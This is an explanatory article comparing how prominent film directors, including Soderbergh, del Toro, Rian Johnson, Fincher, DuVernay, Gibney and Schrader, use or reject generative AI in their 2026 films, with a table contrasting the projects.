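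Both Hicks and Screen Daily's critic preferred the stranger, more decorative images and singled out the cavemen as the worst. The film would probably have had better reviews if Soderbergh had kept to the dream imagery he first described to Filmmaker Magazine.

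## Where do other directors stand on AI?

Well-known directors are divided about AI, but Soderbergh is much less isolated than he was in April 2026. Guillermo del Toro refuses to use generative AI, and Rian Johnson condemns it but defends some technical uses. By December, David Fincher, Ava DuVernay and Alex Gibney had used AI in new films, and Paul Schrader had announced a film whose characters would all be AI-generated. Some of these projects raise harder questions than the Lennon documentary does, because they alter actors' performances, use no actors, or imitate a living man.

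### Was there a backlash from his colleagues?

Talk of a backlash from Soderbergh's colleagues seems to be based mainly on what directors said about AI in general. Netflix Junkie's *Steven Soderbergh Defends Using AI in His John Lennon Documentary* (2026) reported that he knew of criticism, including comments from "several notable figures in the industry", but named none of them.

Guillermo del Toro shouted "Fuck AI!" at Cannes in the same week that Soderbergh's Lennon film premiered there, but he didn't mention Soderbergh. According to The A.V. Club, he was presenting an anniversary screening of *Pan's Labyrinth*, the first film shown at the festival, so he spoke several days before the Lennon premiere. He had also ended a speech at the Gotham Awards with the same words in December 2025, four months before Soderbergh's interview with Filmmaker Magazine.

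The next day at Cannes, Peter Jackson took nearly the opposite position, though he wasn't talking about Soderbergh either. He called AI another tool for creative people, with a condition about rights.

Other filmmakers may well have criticized Soderbergh by name, in private or on social media. But a director who condemns AI in general doesn't necessarily condemn Soderbergh's use of it for ten minutes of dream images in a film they haven't seen. TheWrap suggested that Soderbergh was respected enough in Hollywood to get the benefit of the doubt.

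At least one colleague, *Kids* producer Cary Woods, has supported Soderbergh by name. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Woods (2026) cites the Lennon documentary as an example of AI serving a specific purpose in a project that people direct. He compares AI with sound, digital cameras and computer graphics, and asks what it could put on screen "that we couldn't put there before". That question suits the war film better than the documentary, since animators could have drawn the documentary's winking caveman decades ago.

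### Del Toro's refusal

After the Cannes premiere, Vanity Fair asked Soderbergh what he would say to filmmakers who resist AI, such as his friend del Toro. In the same interview, quoted by Netflix Junkie, he called himself "a believer in exploration" and said he wanted to reach "whatever the new reality of this is as soon as possible". He hoped that if people were open about how they used AI, the industry could work out the best use for it. He started to call limits on its use "guardrails" and then avoided the word. He did not ask del Toro to change his mind in these remarks, and in April he had told Variety that refusing was other people's privilege.

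Guillermo del Toro is unlikely to change his position on AI. In October 2025 he told NPR that when someone emailed to ask what it was, he answered, "I'd rather die." He also said he worried more about "natural stupidity" than artificial intelligence, and that he had given the hero of his *Frankenstein* some of the arrogance of technology executives. At a BFI event in 2024 he said AI could make "semi-compelling screensavers". He thought the value of art depended on what people would risk to be in its presence, not on how little effort it took.

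Del Toro thinks human effort is part of what makes art worth having, and using an image generator for a month wouldn't refute that. Soderbergh's best-known argument, that he fears only what he doesn't understand, has little force here because del Toro doesn't say that the software frightens him. Del Toro's joke about screensavers is a weaker objection because it is about quality, and the software has improved a lot since 2024.

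The two men also have very different budgets. *Frankenstein* reportedly cost about $120 million, and del Toro's crew built a full-size sailing ship on machinery that could tilt the deck. Soderbergh wants a fleet and has no public funding. Del Toro therefore gives up much less by refusing AI. That doesn't make him wrong, but a director with a tenth of his budget would find his example hard to follow.

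### Johnson's case for friction

Rian Johnson, who directed *Knives Out*, spoke to Variety about AI at the Marrakech film festival in November 2026. GeekTyrant's *Rian Johnson Pushes Back Against Hollywood's AI Witch Hunt* quotes his remarks at length. He said that making films is about working with people, and that the idea of improving art by removing the friction from making it "just seems completely nonsensical". He also dismissed the promise that AI will do people's chores so that they can create, saying that Agatha Christie came up with her plots while doing the dishes.

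Soderbergh's recent work offers some support for this. If software could have made the actors in *The Christophers* look younger for free, he might never have thought of filming them from behind, which he came to prefer. But he values AI because it lets him see a wrong version quickly and move on.

But some friction, such as waiting overnight for a computer to render a shot, only delays a film without improving it, and Johnson doesn't claim otherwise. He asked whether highly technical effects tools should be "off limits" merely because they use a form of generative AI. He also objected to people "yelling at Martin Scorsese online" after Scorsese endorsed an AI storyboarding tool. So Johnson needs some way to tell useful difficulty from wasted time, and Soderbergh could accept his argument and still say that using AI for the Lennon images only avoided wasted time.

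That same week, The Playlist's *Rian Johnson On His Next Sci-Fi Thriller, Rejecting AI* (2026) presented Johnson as condemning generative AI, while GeekTyrant presented him as pushing back against a witch hunt. Both descriptions are fair, but each covers only part of his position. His production company has no official rules on AI because, he said, none of the filmmakers it works with has wanted to use it.

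Johnson praised Kathleen Kennedy, the former president of Lucasfilm, for asking what people mean by "AI". Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute, have brought filmmakers, studio executives and technology leaders together since 2023. Rushfield (2026), a journalist who took part, reported in *First Look* in August that the group had published its first framework, which favors AI under human control. Soderbergh could probably accept that framework, since he has said that the software desperately needs supervision. So could Fincher, and perhaps even Schrader, which suggests that the phrase "human control" does little by itself to distinguish their positions.

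### Nolan and Lucas

Christopher Nolan's view matters partly because he is president of the Directors Guild of America, Soderbergh's union. In July he said that AI was arriving at "exactly the wrong time" for filmmaking (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). He pointed to the practical ingenuity of two young directors, Kane Parsons and Curry Barker. They are good evidence that newcomers can succeed without generating their films with AI, but two directors can't show what a generation thinks.

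That same month, George Lucas called AI "progress," while Nolan recommended skepticism (Dunn, 2026, *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies*). By November, Nolan was praising the "excellent language and guardrails" the guild had negotiated with the studios (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*). Those guardrails don't stop a director like Soderbergh from choosing to use AI.

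### Fincher's corrections

Fincher used AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* mainly to alter footage of real actors. Quentin Tarantino wrote the film for Netflix as a follow-up to his own *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*, and Brad Pitt again plays the stuntman Cliff Booth. When an actor looked best in one take and said the line best in another, Fincher combined the picture from the first with the voice from the second and used AI to make the lips match. Directors used to choose between the two takes or bring the actor back to record the line again.

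The Russian film site Фильм Про, citing Variety, reported that Fincher used AI in his new film and that only about 5 percent of the film needed conventional re-recording, which took the actors four or five days (*Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*). Fincher admitted that a few shots were still imperfect.

Filmmakers had done something similar before. In January 2025, the editor of *The Brutalist* revealed that AI had adjusted some of the actors' Hungarian pronunciation, and Adrien Brody still won an Oscar for the film. Fincher's method goes further because it assembles a performance the actor never gave in one piece. Editors also do this when they cut between takes, but then the audience sees the cut.

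David Fincher imagines hiring the same crew, building the same sets, and filming the main shot of a scene 20 or 25 times. AI would then correct the focus, move stray hairs and create close-ups from the existing footage. Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, quoted him as saying that "people will only have to do it 15 times". Actors who have done fifty takes for Fincher may welcome that, but camera operators may object to losing the close-ups they would have filmed.

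Viewers at early screenings thought they saw AI used for much more than lip movements. Landymore (2026) reports in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* that Patrick Tomasso, a filmmaker and critic, described faces that changed mid-scene, "full body performance swaps", and AI-generated signs, fire and traffic. The trailer appears to show two people on a wagon holding the reins of horses that are behind them. Some of these complaints could be about poor conventional effects, as may have been true of the Lennon film. But The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* reported that the credits include a "generative consultant", so the production evidently used generative AI for something.

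Fincher's defense began much like Soderbergh's. "I'm not a Luddite, so I don't fear the unknown," he told the Los Angeles Times. He asked why anyone would stop changing an art form that is only about a hundred years old. After the complaints, he said he didn't understand why people were so upset, according to The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026).

Soderbergh and Fincher differ most about whether the audience should notice the AI. Soderbergh defends his images on the grounds that they are obviously artificial. *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Fincher as saying, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of." Invisibility is a normal aim for effects in a fictional film, and Fincher was famous for invisible effects long before AI. But it means the work fails whenever somebody notices it, as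 many people did this time.

### DuVernay's photographs

DuVernay used AI to animate public-domain photographs in *14th*, her documentary about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees birthright citizenship and equal protection under the law. The film reached Netflix on December 4. "We didn't use it to fabricate a person," she said in October, according to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*, adding that the film has no avatars or invented speech. She compared the effect of the animation to that of a stereoscope, which shows each eye a slightly different photograph so that the scene appears to have depth.

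The comparison suits the subject because stereoscopes were popular when the states ratified the amendment in 1868. But a stereoscope uses two real photographs. Software that starts from one has to invent whatever the camera didn't record, such as the wall behind a man's shoulder and any movement he makes.

DuVernay's images are less spectacular than Soderbergh's cavemen but closer to the historical record, where documentary makers worry most about AI. Anyone who knows that film cameras didn't exist in 1868 will realize the movement is artificial, though some viewers won't think of that. DuVernay said she wanted to bring people closer to the period. She invited them to decide for themselves how they felt about it, which they can do only if they know which photographs she changed.

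Danny Boyle used AI in a similar way, but on a smaller scale. He said his film *Ink* contains about 30 seconds of AI, used to animate "a couple of old photographs". He considers AI useful if filmmakers treat it respectfully and pay any actors it replaces.

### Gibney's Elon Musk

Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, which premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September, includes an AI avatar of Elon Musk and a simulated voice that repeats real quotations (Strange, 2026, *Alex Gibney's Elon Musk Film Has a Wild New Star*). This is roughly what people wrongly accused Soderbergh of doing to Lennon. Unlike Lennon, Musk is alive, and he is hostile to the film. His lawyer threatened legal action over its claims.

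Gibney's use of real quotations is a partial defense, but the software supplies the tone, as it did in Morgan Neville's imitation of Anthony Bourdain. In a critical film, that can make a remark sound crueler or sillier than it was. In Gibney's favor, Musk is one of the most powerful people in the world and, unlike Bourdain, who was dead, can tell a huge audience that he never spoke those lines aloud. The avatar may also be so plainly artificial that nobody takes it for footage of Musk. If it isn't, the film needs a label much more than Soderbergh's does.

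Strange noticed little outcry and wondered whether people would have reacted differently to an unflattering AI version of Tom Hanks. They probably would have. A rule about digital replicas isn't worth much if it protects only people the audience likes, so critics who objected to an imaginary AI Lennon should at least explain why a real AI Musk is acceptable.

### Schrader's missing actors

Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, has gone furthest in embracing AI. In September he said he planned to make *Three Guns at Dawn* with AI-generated characters instead of well-known actors. The Playlist's *‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026) quoted him dismissing fears about employment: "Those jobs are gone, babe."

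He also explained how AI revived the project. According to a quotation in Strange, he had sent the script to actors, but no Black actors wanted to be in a film with no good Black characters, and the project "sort of died". Then, he said, "AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors. We're making them!"

Schrader could also argue that "nobody lost work here", as Soderbergh does, since his film had died before AI revived it, but that argument only addresses lost work. The actors who turned Schrader down had used the one power an actor has over a script, which is to refuse it. When enough of them refused, he had to rewrite the script, find other actors or give up. With AI he can ignore them. Soderbergh's caveman, by contrast, replaced at most someone who would have been glad of a day's work, not an actor who had refused the part.

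Soderbergh has shown no interest in doing this, since scenes that depend on performance are where he sees the least use for AI.

### How the projects compare

| Project | What AI makes | Does it imitate a real person? | Does it replace performers? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon documentary | About ten minutes of mostly surreal images | Not Lennon or Ono, but Napoleon appears | A few at most, such as the cavemen | Soderbergh described it before the premiere |
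| Soderbergh's war film (planned) | Warships and sea battles | No sign of it | Possibly distant sailors | Soderbergh announced it before he had funding |
| *Cliff Booth* | Lip movements and other alterations | It alters the film's own actors | Mostly fewer retakes and less re-recording | A press report in March, then viewers' complaints and Fincher's interviews |
| *14th* | Depth and movement in old photographs | It alters real photographs | No | DuVernay discussed it at the festival premiere |
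| *Musk* | An avatar and a simulated voice | Yes, Elon Musk | Possibly a voice actor | Press reports at the premiere |
| *Three Guns at Dawn* (planned) | All the characters | Not as far as is known | Yes, the whole cast | Schrader announced it |

The Lennon documentary is among the mildest projects by most of these measures, although it probably contains more wholly invented imagery than *14th*. Soderbergh chose AI cavemen over an actor, and Netflix Junkie reported that he thought the scene was funnier that way. But he used no living person's face or voice, and he gave audiences more warning than Fincher did.

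Bloomberg reported in March that Fincher was using tools on *Cliff Booth* from InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, which Netflix bought for as much as $600 million. Few viewers would have remembered that report in November. On November 21, *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI* (Yee, 2026) still described the AI in the film as a matter of "claims." Fincher's detailed explanation appeared four days later, in a podcast he had recorded before critics saw the film, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans*. He was apparently willing to talk about the AI, but people had already complained about it by the time his explanation came out.

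But directors who are open about AI don't always show restraint in how they plan to use it. Schrader has been as frank as anyone in the table, and actors have more reason to fear his plan than any of the others.

### Was Soderbergh unusual?

In April, Soderbergh was unusual among famous directors in embracing AI, but he was not alone. Darren Aronofsky had founded an AI-focused studio, Primordial Soup, and formed a partnership with Google DeepMind in 2025. Doug Liman was using AI on *Killing Satoshi*. Soderbergh differed from them in that he volunteered that he had used AI in a film nobody had seen, promised to use much more of it in his next one, and kept giving interviews about it after people objected.

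By December, it was much less remarkable for a director to defend AI publicly. Besides the directors in the table, Boyle and Affleck had defended using it in their own films, and Scorsese had endorsed it for storyboards. Netflix's Ted Sarandos had told investors that the company had used generative AI in 300 projects, far more than the number of directors who have discussed it in public. Soderbergh is still unusual in how willing he is to act as a spokesperson for the technology, and in how often he admits that he doesn't know where its use should stop.

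These examples don't show what most directors think. Reporters interview famous people with films to promote, and they are especially likely to ask about AI when a film uses it. The examples also aren't independent. The A.V. Club grouped *Ink*, *Animals*, *14th* and *Cliff Booth* as Netflix films, so one company's policy may explain part of the apparent shift in directors' views.

In December 2025, Equity, the British performers' union, asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better AI protections. About three-quarters of them voted, and 99 percent of those said yes. Refusing was a bargaining tactic, so members who don't mind AI also had a reason to vote yes, and the result doesn't show what directors think. But the vote is a useful addition to a list of celebrities' opinions, because performers, whose faces a studio can copy,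 have different interests from the people who decide how to use the copies.

Soderbergh has said he wants to find out how audiences react to realistic AI images, and *Cliff Booth* is the most prominent test so far. According to Landymore, the film's first reviews were solid, but the argument about AI then overwhelmed them. That should worry Soderbergh more than del Toro's slogan, because his own warships will also have to look real.
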